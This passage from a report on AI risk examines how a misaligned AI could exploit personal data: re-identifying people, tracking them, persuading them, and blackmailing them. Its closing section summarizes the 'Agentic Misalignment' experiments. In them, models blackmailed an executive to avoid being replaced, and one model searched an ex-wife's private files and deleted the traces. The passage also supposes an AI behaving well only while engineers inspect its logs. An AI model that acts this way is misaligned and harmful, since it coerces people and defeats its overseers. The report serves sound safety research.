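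Their most relevant finding for a misaligned AI is that agents sometimes link identities without being asked. The researchers built pairs of ten-record tables with exactly one person in both and requested a routine analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 70 to 80 percent of cases, and GPT-5 in up to 25 percent. Such small tables made the match easy to find. Still, an agent working with a company's customer database could re-identify people while doing its assigned work, and a reviewer would have no separate search to notice.

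Instructions to respect privacy sharply reduced this linking, but they may affect what a model reports more than what it finds out. When Wen and Li told models not to identify anyone, in 37 percent of the cases where a model withheld a name, it had already retrieved it.

It has been clear since November that some models can identify an author without searching. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models one text at a time, without web access or a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55 percent of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had been public. It also gave the right username for 69 percent of comments by very active Reddit users. The models seem to recognize people whose writing was in their training data. A related model,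 Claude Opus 5.5, named fewer than 2 percent of the authors it said it did not know. A commissioner who has published columns for 20 years might therefore be recognizable from one anonymous post, while one who has written little would be safe from this method.

### When most records have no findable owner

Every profile in the Hacker News test belonged to someone a web search could find, but an ordinary collection would also include people it could not. Suppose an AI has 1,000 profiles, of which only 100 have a findable owner. At the study's rates, it would name about 67 of those 100 correctly. In the study, 7.4 percent of profiles (25 of 338) were given a wrong name. If wrong guesses are equally common where no match exists, the AI would give about 74 wrong names across all 1,000 profiles, and fewer than half of its roughly 141 names would be right.

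Lermen and colleagues give the general formula. Let π be the share of profiles with a findable owner. Of these, the AI names a share *c* correctly and a share *w* wrongly. It also puts some name, necessarily wrong, to a share *u* of the profiles without a findable owner. Then

precision = π*c* / (π*c* + π*w* + (1 − π)*u*).

The example sets *c* at 0.67 and both *w* and *u* at 0.074. Changing only π gives these results for 1,000 profiles:

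| Profiles with a findable owner | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 669 | 74 | 90% |
| 500 | 334 | 74 | 82% |
| 100 | 67 | 74 | 48% |
| 10 | 7 | 74 | 8% |

The value of *u* is an assumption. The Swiss location study offers a rough check, since its agent wrongly named one of 16 unfindable people, or 6 percent. With so few cases, though, the true rate could be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 30 percent. The right value of π depends heavily on the kind of record. In the Swiss study, 25 of the 43 volunteers could be named from public sources, because a location trail contains a home address. The 43 verified matches among 1,250 interviews suggest a much smaller share for short redacted texts.

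An AI could keep its precision high by naming only the people it is surest of. In another Reddit test, Lermen and colleagues estimate that their system could still find 9 percent of the matchable users at 90 percent precision, even if only one profile in 10,000 had a match. That estimate is fragile because the test included only 5,000 profiles without a match. If matches were that rare, a single wrong guess among those profiles would have put precision below 5 percent, so the estimate must use a confidence cutoff at which the system made no wrong guesses about them. Precision of 90 percent would require an error rate of one in a million, which 5,000 profiles can't establish. When matches are scarce but not that rare, a careful AI can still avoid naming large numbers of wrong people, though it will find fewer of the right ones.

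Even the 48 percent list is useful to an AI that can tolerate many errors. If the AI is sending fraudulent emails, a wrong name usually results in one ignored message. At $1 to $4 a profile, the list's 67 correct names cost $15 to $60 each.

The commission agent can't replace a commissioner it misses with a stranger, though starting with five names helps. If all five had anonymous accounts and had left as many clues as the people in the LinkedIn test, the agent would find about two of them at 45 percent recall. Some commissioners probably have no such account. A threat based on a false match could also expose the agent, but with only five targets it can put far more effort into checking each match.

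### Cheaper, or more capable?

Lermen and colleagues say that language models mainly lower the cost of work a skilled investigator could already do, since such a person would recognize the same clues. The most recent comparison, in Paleka, Lermen and colleagues' *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (2026), supports this. AI agents matched professional investigators at answering intrusive questions about the families, relationships and whereabouts of consenting volunteers, at one-eighteenth of the cost. The agents started from a known person, so the comparison tests how well an AI can add to a file on someone, not whether it can work out who an unnamed file describes. The volunteers' median estimate was that a full dossier would take a person 30 hours to compile. According to a Chinese press report, 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), the 89 volunteers who read their dossiers gave them an average of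 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy.

Recognizing an author from a single text fits this account less well. A colleague might know a friend's style, but no investigator remembers the prose of thousands of researchers. The models appear to have an ability that nobody could previously have paid an investigator for, although it works only on people who have written a lot.

Cost matters most to an AI with a great many targets. According to 爱范儿, an investigation cost $16 with the AI agent and nearly $300 with a professional. For a million people, that is $16 million instead of almost $300 million, and nobody could hire enough investigators anyway. For five commissioners, the saving is about $1,400, which would hardly decide whether the commission agent succeeds. The commission agent gains more from not having to hire a private investigator, who would be an unwitting helper and might ask who the client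 was and why they wanted the information.

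## What have armies, spies and criminals gained from location data and leaked records?

Putting a name to a record is only the second of the four steps from data to power. The last two are inferring something useful and acting on it. Nobody has observed a misaligned AI use personal data for either, but armies, spies and criminals have done both for years. Their results are the best available evidence of how useful the data is, but the sample is skewed because journalists publish their successes, armies and spies hide theirs, and hardly anyone reports data that turned out to be useless.

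### Following soldiers

US Central Command directs American forces in the Middle East. In April 2026, during US military operations against Iran, it told Congress in answers to written questions that it had received several threat reports of adversaries using commercially available phone locations to "target or surveil" its personnel in the region. US Senator Wyden (2026) released the answers that May with a letter signed by 14 members of Congress.

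The answer about adversaries is four sentences long and names no adversary, incident or casualty. "Target or surveil" could mean a missile strike or quiet observation. In their letter, the lawmakers go further and treat the answer as confirmation that adversaries are using the data to target troops. Satter (2026) reports in *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says* that the lawmakers tried and failed to learn more. CSIS's *The European Front in Commercial Data Exploitation* guesses that the adversary was Iran, or else China or Russia.

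The statement is good evidence that the military takes the threat seriously, but it doesn't show that any attack depended on bought data. Iran had other ways to find targets. Large bases don't move, and in July Reuters reported concerns that videos posted online by American personnel were helping Iran target them.

In 2016, a defense contractor briefing the US Joint Special Operations Command showed that he had used location data to follow phones from American bases that housed special operations units to an abandoned cement factory in Syria. The factory was reportedly a staging post for US special forces and their allies. The contractor was warning his own side, so no attack followed. According to Wyden's letter, the Pentagon later bought location data from this contractor and other brokers.

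The contractor could identify the site from a phone that had been at one of those bases and then appeared at a Syrian cement factory, without knowing who owned the phone. An adversary looking for a place can therefore sometimes skip linking data to a person. But the contractor did need to know which American bases to start from.

In 2024, reporters from Wired and two German outlets repeated the exercise on a larger scale. A US broker had given them a free sample of 3.6 billion phone locations in Germany, according to heise's *Media research* (Wyden's letter gives the figure as 3 billion). The reporters found 12,313 devices that seemed to spend time at or near at least 11 US military and intelligence sites.

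*Tackling Data Brokerage Threats to American National Security* (Sherman, 2024) quotes the reporters' finding that up to 189 devices had sent 38,474 signals, about 200 per device, from inside Büchel, an air base where the United States reportedly stores nuclear weapons. The reporters could work out entrances, working hours and routes off the base. Four phones from another base, Ramstein, were tracked to brothels. Sherman adds that counting the phones inside a building is enough to tell when it is least guarded. The reporters did nothing with their findings except publish them.

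In Brussels, some of the same reporters did name people. *Targeting the EU* describes how they found the home addresses of five current or former EU staff, three of them in senior positions. Two of the five confirmed that the data was right. Five is few compared with the roughly 1,000 devices that appeared in the European Commission's headquarters and the European Parliament, but the reporters were not trying to name everyone. Their samples also averaged fewer than eight readings per device in those buildings, so many devices may have had too few readings to reveal a home address.

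Targets can try to keep themselves out of the data, with mixed results. The US armed services now disable advertising IDs on the phones they issue, though the Air Force did not finish doing so on Windows and Android devices until July 2026. An advertising-technology specialist quoted in The Straits Times' *US military turns off ad trackers on devices amid Middle East targeting* (2026) expects this to keep those phones out of many bulk sales. Yet location data from military sites is reportedly still for sale. Wyden and Harrigan (2026) suggest three possible reasons: some units may have acted late or incompletely, brokers may recognize phones by other technical details, or the data may come from personal phones. Central Command's troops may still carry their own phones.

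Careless companions can also expose a careful person. US agencies could follow the Russian president through the phones of his entourage, according to a book by the journalist Byron Tau that Charter97 summarizes in *American Special Services Learn To Track Putin's Movements*.

### Finding informants and spies

The most violent case involving an organization comes from Mexico City. In 2018, while the FBI was working on the case of the drug lord El Chapo, a person connected to his cartel told an agent that the cartel had hired a hacker. The hacker watched people entering and leaving the US embassy and picked out an FBI official. The hacker used the official's phone number to get the phone's call records and locations, then used the city's cameras to see whom the official met. The cartel used this information to intimidate and, in some instances, kill potential sources and witnesses, according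 to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025).

The account is secondhand. The inspector general, an internal watchdog auditing the FBI's defenses, relied on the FBI, its case agent and the cartel's acquaintance. The audit gives no death count. The hacker got into phone and camera systems, and the audit describes no purchase of advertising data.

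Phone records had already exposed informants in 2011, when the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah captured several people who were informing for the CIA in Beirut. Landau (2025), in *The FBI's Dangerous Failure to Adapt to the Digital Age*, explains that Hezbollah had obtained phone companies' records and looked for small sets of people who communicated only with one another. The informants stood out because their caution had produced this pattern. Hezbollah could get the records fairly easily because it effectively controlled large parts of the city.

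The largest known theft of US government personnel files came to light in 2015. Hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, which handled vetting for most federal agencies. The records cover debts, drug use, mental health treatment, relatives and foreign contacts, so they reveal far more than a data broker's profile. Sherman and most American officials attribute the theft to the Chinese government.

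Little is publicly known about what China did with the files. The clearest effect was that the CIA withdrew officers from the US embassy in Beijing as a precaution, according to The Washington Post. The CIA kept its own vetting records elsewhere, so a supposed diplomat with no file in the stolen collection might be a spy. An adversary with a second list to compare against a leak can therefore learn from who is missing.

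### Naming Navalny's poisoners

In August 2020 the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight from Siberia, and laboratories later found that he had been exposed to a nerve agent. That December, while no police force in any country was investigating, a group of journalists published the suspects' names in Bellingcat's *FSB Team of Chemical Weapon Experts Implicated in Alexey Navalny Novichok Poisoning* (2020).

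The investigative group Bellingcat, working with The Insider, Der Spiegel and CNN, used flight records, leaked databases and call metadata to identify at least 15 members of a secret unit in the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Call metadata shows who phoned whom, when and from where. Between 2017 and 2020, members of the unit made 37 trips to places Navalny also visited, usually on different flights and sometimes under false names.

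One trip matched Navalny's plans but not his actual movements, and it was almost as strong evidence as the trips that matched both. In April 2017 two members flew to Astrakhan. Navalny had bought a ticket there, but an attacker threw a corrosive liquid in his face the day before he was due to fly, and he never arrived.

The journalists relied on Russia's black market, where people with access to phone company and government databases sell individual records, and not only on freely available leaks. This report counts those sellers as unwitting helpers. The results also needed checking, and Meduza's *It's always a choice* (2020) reports that Navalny's own foundation retraced the lead investigator's steps.

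The data then allowed Navalny to phone one of the men, posing as a senior official's aide, and get him to talk about the operation. The United States and Britain later imposed sanctions on several members of the unit. Russia prosecuted none of them, and Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024. A few journalists had exposed a closely guarded state secret, but this did not weaken the state's hold on power.

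### The Minnesota shootings

In June 2025 a gunman disguised as a police officer went to the homes of Minnesota legislators at night. He killed Melissa Hortman, a leading Democrat in the state House, and her husband, and wounded state senator John Hoffman and his wife. According to an FBI affidavit, the man charged with the attacks had notebooks that listed dozens of officials and several people-search sites. Data brokers run these sites and compile public records into files on named individuals. Sherman (2026) writes in *Dear Chatbots* that stalkers and abusers have used such brokers to find their victims for decades, and that people who want to attack public servants now do the same.

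The sites may have made almost no difference to the two shootings. The New York Times reported that Hortman's campaign website had given her home address and that Hoffman's official page had given his, so the gunman could have found both houses without a broker. The sites may still have saved him time or supplied other addresses on his list.

### What the data did, and what people did

| Case | Data | What it revealed | Who used it | Known outcome |
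|---|---|---|---|---|
| US forces in the Middle East, 2026 | Commercial phone locations | Not disclosed | Unnamed adversaries | Threat reports, but no attack publicly tied to the data |
| Special forces in Syria, 2016 | Commercial phone locations | A staging post | A US contractor | A warning to the military |
| Military sites in Germany, 2024 | A broker's free sample | Routines at 11 or more sites | Journalists | Publication |
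| FBI official in Mexico City, 2018 | Phone records and locations, city cameras | The official's contacts | A drug cartel | Intimidation and killings |
| CIA informants in Beirut, 2011 | Phone companies' records | Closed groups of callers | Hezbollah | Capture of informants |
| US personnel files, 2015 | Stolen background checks | Private histories of 21.5 million people | China, according to US officials | CIA withdrawals from Beijing, otherwise mostly unknown |
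| Navalny's poisoners, 2020 | Call, flight and leaked records | At least 15 FSB operatives | Journalists | Publication and sanctions |
| Minnesota legislators, 2025 | People-search sites, reportedly | Home addresses | A gunman | Two people dead and two wounded |

In most of these cases, people used the data to find someone or something with little money or labour. The reporters in Germany got their sample for free, one hacker apparently did the cartel's surveillance, and a contractor found the Syrian staging post. This kind of tracking once required teams of people on the ground.

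Those who used the information to find people still needed someone to harm them in person. The cartel had killers, Hezbollah had fighters who could seize informants, and the Minnesota gunman went to the houses himself. Only the journalists got a result from the information alone, because they could publish without going near their subjects.

In Mexico City, Beirut and the Navalny investigation, the crucial records came from phone networks and showed who had been in contact with whom. Advertising data does not normally include call records. The cases that rest purely on commercial location data are demonstrations, journalism and Central Command's vague statement. They show that the data can reveal sensitive movements, but no public case yet shows an army winning a battle, or even hitting a target, because of it.

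Nobody observed the same adversary trying without the data, so how much the data helped is a matter of judgment. It probably helped most where the target was hidden. Bellingcat could hardly have found 15 secret operatives by reading the news, but anyone could have looked up a Minnesota legislator. Like the legislators, the five utility commissioners are easy to find, because their names, offices and hearing dates are public. An agent trying to stop their vote might still have trouble changing their minds.

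### Would an AI gain as much?

An AI could watch more people than any of these adversaries, which would give it a clear advantage. Bellingcat's team analyzed metadata from hundreds of thousands of phone connections to understand one unit. Software agents could do similar work on many organizations at once. Ordinary chatbots already do some of the simplest searches. Sherman cites a test by the technology site Futurism in which Grok, xAI's chatbot, gave correct current home addresses for at least 10 of 33 people who were not public figures.

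Watching more people helps only if the watcher can act on what it learns. Suppose a cartel can intimidate ten witnesses a month. Locating 10,000 witnesses lets it choose the ten who matter most, but it can still intimidate only ten a month. An AI without human help has no gunmen, so better location data does little for any plan that requires force. It can do much more online, where it can send messages, publish documents or impersonate someone, as Navalny did by phone.

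A misaligned AI might try to get strangers to commit violence for it. Sherman cites a US intelligence assessment that hackers working for Iran's Revolutionary Guards had published personal details of American officials to incite violence against them. This tactic needs no soldiers and no accomplice who knows the plan. But it is unreliable, because the publisher can't choose who responds or when, and it attracts police attention. Sherman mentions no attack that resulted from the Iranian attempt.

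Adversaries with a state or territory behind them could also withstand being discovered. The FSB's operatives were safe in Russia after their names became public, and Hezbollah did not have to fear the phone companies whose records it took. An AI runs on computers that their owners can switch off, so it would have to keep its surveillance secret for longer than these groups did, or first find somewhere to run that its opponents could not reach. But it has no body to imprison, so some of the threats that restrain human criminals would not apply.

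A lack of local knowledge is less of a handicap than it once was. The contractor knew which bases housed special forces, and Bellingcat had spent years investigating Russia's chemical weapons program before it came across the FSB unit. Current AI models have been trained on most of what such experts have published. That leaves out facts nobody has written down, such as which guard is lazy or which colleagues have fallen out, which location data will rarely reveal.

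Of these methods, exposure carries over best to an AI, but in the Navalny case it relied on Bellingcat's reputation, its well-known partners and evidence about an attempted murder. An anonymous AI would have to persuade an established outlet to take its material, or release records that others could check. Even then, exposure works mainly on people who answer to voters, courts or employers, so a utility commissioner is more vulnerable to it than an FSB officer.

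By following the FBI official, the cartel learned who was helping the investigation. A misaligned AI would similarly benefit from knowing who suspected it, and the best sources would be its own company's messages and call records. It could use this information without force or an audience. For example, if it learned that two engineers had begun to examine its logs, it could behave well until they stopped.

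## Would detailed profiles make an AI more persuasive?

An AI that cannot use force has to rely largely on words. It can threaten people, or it can try to persuade them, which means changing what they believe or decide through argument or advice. Personal data might help it choose arguments that suit each listener.

Personal data matters here only if it makes an AI more persuasive than it would be without the data. Discussions often confuse the gain from personal data with the AI's overall persuasiveness. A study that compares an AI's tailored letter with no letter, or with a lobbyist's letter, measures the AI's general skill and the data's effect together. To isolate the data's effect, researchers have to use the same AI to persuade two groups and let it use personal data for only one of them.

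AI persuades people fairly well without detailed profiles of them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people, and only one of the studies it reviewed used personalization. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites experiments in which models were more persuasive than political consultants and people with an incentive to persuade.

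### A debate experiment and its correction

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4 for about ten minutes, on topics such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In some debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds of a participant agreeing more with the opponent afterward were 81.2 percent higher against GPT-4 with these facts than against a human without them.

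That comparison changes both the debater and the data. Even without the facts, GPT-4 had 21.9 percent higher odds than a human, although that difference could easily be chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so the facts raised GPT-4's odds by roughly 49 percent.

The paper originally reported this gain as statistically significant. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues published *Author Correction* (2026), which acknowledged a calculation error. The gain was 48.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.9 to +127.6 percent, so the data are compatible with no benefit or with more than doubled odds. Human debaters who received the same facts did no better than those who didn't. A month after the correction, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still attributed the full 81.2 percent to personalization.

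### A much larger comparison

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had enough participants to detect small effects. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

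The researchers used personal data in three ways. They told some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it. They trained others on past conversations together with the participants' opinions and nine demographic and political facts. In the third, a second model with access to the same kinds of data picked the reply most likely to persuade that person. Together, these methods added 0.43 points, and no single method added more than one point. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so the personal data accounted for about a twentieth of the effect.

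Other changes did more:

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Using personal data | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Picking replies with a model trained on earlier conversations | 2.32 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |

The 2.32-point gain was for openly available models. For commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively, the same method added only 0.63 points. The most persuasive models made many checkable claims, many of them false, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. On that estimate, one or two more claims would add as much persuasion as the personal data.

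The models without personal data still knew something about their listeners, because people reveal what they think in conversation. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* shows that a model may need little else. In that experiment, 955 people told a model about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held, and the model argued against it with facts. Their confidence in the belief fell by similar amounts whether the researchers introduced the model as an AI or as a human expert. An AI that can get someone talking may therefore gain little from a data broker's file on them.

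### Why other trials disagree

Researchers disagree partly because they compare personalized messages with different things. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes, for example, four political experiments by Lin and colleagues. In the first three, every persuasive chatbot tailored its answers to the participant's political preferences, and a later analysis ranked personalization as the most effective strategy. The fourth added a group that received untailored answers and found no significant difference between the tailored and untailored groups.

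Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, reported that ChatGPT's messages had more influence when matched to people's psychological profiles, in studies with 1,788 participants. Some of their measures were ratings of how persuasive a message seemed, and others were of willingness to pay or donate. But when Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) measured political opinions in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, they found that GPT-4's tailored messages were persuasive but no more so than its generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found no clear advantage for customized messages on controversial American issues. Hackenburg and Margetts conceded in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that a null result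 with one model and one set of facts about recipients does not rule out better methods.

Two trials from 2026 suggest that the kind of data matters more than the amount. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three drug-company stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a preassigned ranking, and then ranked them again. When the AI tied its case to the person's income, household, occupation and values, 59.2 percent changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 percent when it did not, although the evidence and recommendation were the same. Participants did not rate the personalized AI as detectably more trustworthy or intelligent, so they might not have noticed a reason to be on guard. Matching the AI's tone to their personality had no reliable effect on their decisions.

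Yazan and colleagues got the opposite result with 407 people, who decided whether a fictional city should approve a flood-protection budget that experts recommended. An assistant then argued against the experts, sometimes explaining its points through the person's job, studies or hobbies. The neutral version was the most persuasive. This may be because a love of cycling has nothing to do with a flood budget, whereas income and values bear on how someone should invest. The assistant also announced that it was using the person's background, which may have seemed like a gimmick.

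*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier experiments, similarly suggests that personalization may work best when it guides another choice, such as which statistics to present. For the commission agent, the useful fact about a commissioner would be her main objection to the rule, which she has probably stated in a hearing.

Personal data may also make an AI less persuasive than expected when people hold strong opinions. In the debate experiment, GPT-4 with personal facts lost its statistically clear advantage over human debaters on the topics people felt most strongly about. Rahman and colleagues chose stocks that people could reasonably rank in any order, and most participants had little reason to defend their first choice. A commissioner who has spent months on a rule has more reason to defend their view of it.

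Wrong data can do harm. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations. Correctly personalized messages raised more money than generic ones in one of its two studies, but messages written for the wrong demographic group consistently did worse than generic ones. Let *q* be the chance that a detail is right, *g* the gain if it is right and *h* the loss if it is wrong. Using the detail helps on average only if

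*q* > *h* / (*g* + *h*).

If a correct detail helps as much as a wrong one hurts, using a detail helps on average only when it is right more than half the time. The brokers' "IT decision-maker" labels were right at most 18 percent of the time, so an AI would do better to ignore them. An AI with a file can in principle always write the generic letter, so the file would make it less persuasive only if it misjudged which details to trust.

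Tests on simulated listeners overstate how much profiles help with persuasion. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test in which models try to persuade simulated clients, models were significantly more persuasive when they had access to the client's full profile. But a simulated client has little to it beyond its profile, so a model with the profile knows almost everything about the client, and no file describes a real person that completely.

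### Companions and agents with memory

A nine-minute conversation may be too short for personal knowledge to matter. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Some of the chatbots could draw on previous conversations, and participants noticed, rating their memory at 83.6 out of 100 compared with 33.0 for the others. But memory didn't make the chatbots more engaging, likeable or helpful. It moved people about 3 points toward seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool, while a warm, companion-like manner moved them about 14.

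Warmth also made chatbots without memory seem 13 points more personalized. An AI could therefore make someone feel known without having a profile of them.

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice over five days from a chatbot that had a summary of a long questionnaire about them, a memory of the previous days' conversations, or neither. All three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot at about the same rate. People with a personalized chatbot were initially less willing to take its advice. Personal data can't fully explain this, because the memory version had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers suspect that its instructions to personalize played a part.

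People did, however, increase their disclosure of personal information faster when the chatbot remembered them. They also accepted a slightly larger number of plausible suggestions in a task at the end, though this finding was exploratory. Over a long campaign, continued contact may therefore give an AI fresher and more relevant information than it could buy.

Researchers are already designing agents to use such information. *MERIT* (2026) describes an agent designed to persuade people through recurring conversations over several years. It keeps separate records of what each person has discussed, how trusting and receptive they are now, which strategies have worked on them, and how they make concessions. The agent gets all of this from talking to the person. By contrast, the chatbots in the two long trials had no assigned position to argue for, so those trials measured attachment and openness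 to advice but did not test sustained attempts to change someone's mind.

### The argument on LessWrong

*Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?* (2023) was posted by a user called markov on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI risk. It argues that a manipulator needs a good simulation of its target, and that "More data about you = a better simulation of you." It claims that large technology companies hold enough data for an AI to understand people's motives better than those people do. The post proposes privacy as a way to gain time and limit deception, but grants that privacy would hardly help against an AI that simply killed people.

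Several commenters doubted that data about any one person matters so much. One distinguished a model of a particular person from a model of people in general, which an AI could learn from the millions who don't guard their data. In reply, markov agreed that nobody could realistically stop the general models from improving, but hoped at least to protect small groups such as AI safety researchers.

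The trials mostly support this objection. Hackenburg and colleagues tested something close to a general model by training one on about 56,000 conversations to predict which replies change minds. For openly available models, it increased persuasion five times as much as personal data about the listener did. For commercial models, the two gains were similar. But much of the persuasion seems to have come from facts about the issue, which an AI can present without a deep model of anyone. Keeping one person's data private would do little to prevent persuasion through a general model or through facts.

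A commenter who had worked on advertising systems argued that people fall into groups, so an AI need only recognize someone's group and use the strategy that works on it. This explains why an individual might gain little by hiding their data, but the political trials don't clearly support the idea that different groups need different strategies. Giving the models people's age, education and party made them only slightly more persuasive, which suggests that the same arguments work on most groups, at least for the issues in those trials.

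Another reply was that learning about a person has diminishing returns, and the commenter guessed that the curve is roughly logarithmic. On such a curve, the first 500 of 1,000 records supply about 90 percent of what all 1,000 would, so a thirty-year-old who starts protecting their data now has already given away most of what it would reveal. This is plausible for predicting someone's typical behavior, but none of these trials tested it by increasing the amount of data step by step. It also assumes that the records are of similar value, when a commissioner's thousandth email might be the one in which she tells a colleague that she fears the rule will not survive a court challenge.

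The sharpest exchange was about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent and promised to target voters by personality. The post originally cited the company as proof that microtargeting had changed people's preferences on a large scale. Commenters objected that the company's data was far too crude to have had much effect and that it had a commercial reason to exaggerate its influence. In response, markov agreed to remove the claim.

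The trials can't establish what Cambridge Analytica achieved, but they make a large effect unlikely. Modern language models gained less than a point from personalization, even with accurate facts that people had supplied about themselves. One dissenter warned against concluding that prediction doesn't work on people, since companies can experiment constantly and keep whatever changes behavior. That is a fair point, and the model trained on past conversations worked in a similar way. But this method requires records of many people's responses, which an AI can collect without a detailed profile of its next target.

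### One person, studied for months

The trials report average effects across hundreds or thousands of people, which can hide a large effect on a few. If personal data moved one person in 50 by 21.5 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average gain would be the same 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found. An AI trying to change public opinion would care about the average, but the commission agent might need only one commissioner to change sides and could concentrate on whoever seemed easiest to persuade.

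The AI would also have to get the commissioner's attention. The researchers paid their participants, so the participants had a reason to read the messages or keep talking. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would sit through long, fact-heavy political discussions with an AI outside a survey. Personal data may be more useful for getting a busy official to reply than for persuading them afterward, but trials with paid participants can't measure that.

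A conversation might shift a commissioner's opinion without changing her vote. If her support for the rule falls from 80 to 70 out of 100, she still votes for it, and she will also hear from her staff, her colleagues and the rule's supporters. In a follow-up to the large British study, around 40 percent of the initial change in opinion remained after a month.

The persuaders in these trials had questionnaires, short profiles and summaries of earlier chats. None had a year of someone's private correspondence or spent months trying arguments on one influential person and adjusting to the responses. An ethics board would be unlikely to approve such a study without the person's informed consent, and a person who knew about the study would behave differently. The commission agent could not do much of this in the three weeks before the vote. But an assistant that had managed a commissioner's email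 for a year would already know whose advice she takes, which arguments she dismisses, and what has changed her mind before.

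## Could an AI use personal data to blackmail or intimidate people?

An assistant that has read a commissioner's email for a year may also know something she badly wants to keep private. It could blackmail her into changing her vote by threatening to reveal the secret, even if her opinion of the rule stayed the same. Blackmail adds to an AI's power only if the AI is willing to make the threat and the target gives in. Experiments with AI systems provide evidence on the first condition, and the record of human blackmailers provides evidence on the second.

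### The 2025 experiment

In a 2025 experiment described in *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of the email at an invented company. In the main version, the model was called Alex and had instructions to promote American interests. The company emails it read showed that management was moving away from that goal, that a new executive would replace Alex later that day, and that the executive was having an affair. Alex could send messages without anyone's approval.

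Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 runs. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80, and GPT-4o in 15. In an earlier demonstration, the model inferred the affair from a message about a tie left under a bed, then sent a threat that hinted at the affair.

Whether a model resorted to blackmail depended on its motive as much as on the secret it had found. When the replacement had the same goals as the model, Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed in 86 percent of runs, but GPT-4.1 stopped almost entirely. With neither a replacement nor a conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone, although the affair was still in the email.

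The 96 percent comes from a scenario that the researchers had repeatedly adjusted to make two Claude models misbehave, so it does not predict how often an AI would blackmail people in ordinary use. They also closed off the alternatives by having the emails imply that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that nobody above him was reachable, and that his likely successors agreed with him. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic stressed it had limited the models' choices. A real agent could usually object, ask for a delay or do nothing.

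The scenario also put the affair and the shutdown close together in a small set of emails, which comes close to suggesting blackmail. Anthropic calls this a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, after the playwright's rule that a gun shown on stage must eventually be fired. In a real inbox, thousands of messages might separate the two facts.

When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was in a test. This counts against some critics' suspicion that models in such tests are playing along with an obvious fiction. It isn't conclusive, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behavior. A direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered the model's blackmail rate from 96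 to 37 percent.

### What has changed since

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on this test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace the earlier failures to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats and so hadn't prepared Claude to act on its own with tools like email. They think Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when it was given a different name.

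Training Claude on examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced misbehavior on three tests, including the blackmail one, only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which the AI also gave good ethical reasons for resisting reduced it to about 3 percent. Training Claude to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as the best of these methods and used about 1/28 as much data. Because those conversations look nothing like the tests, the improvement is more likely to carry over to new situations.

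A perfect score is weaker evidence when a model was trained on scenarios built like the test, as Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 both were. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often in unfamiliar situations than later Claude models did. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 percent when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognizing a test. That is far below 96 percent, but an agent that blackmailed people that often in such situations would still be dangerous. The improvement also concerns only one developer's models.

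Lynch and colleagues describe two simulations in which another developer's model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, searched private files to help a user gain leverage over someone. In the first, a man asked it to search folders that his ex-wife had left synced on a laptop and find anything useful for their divorce settlement, without revealing the source. The model noted the ethical problem, then compiled a summary of her finances and medical liabilities. It also deleted the traces when he asked.

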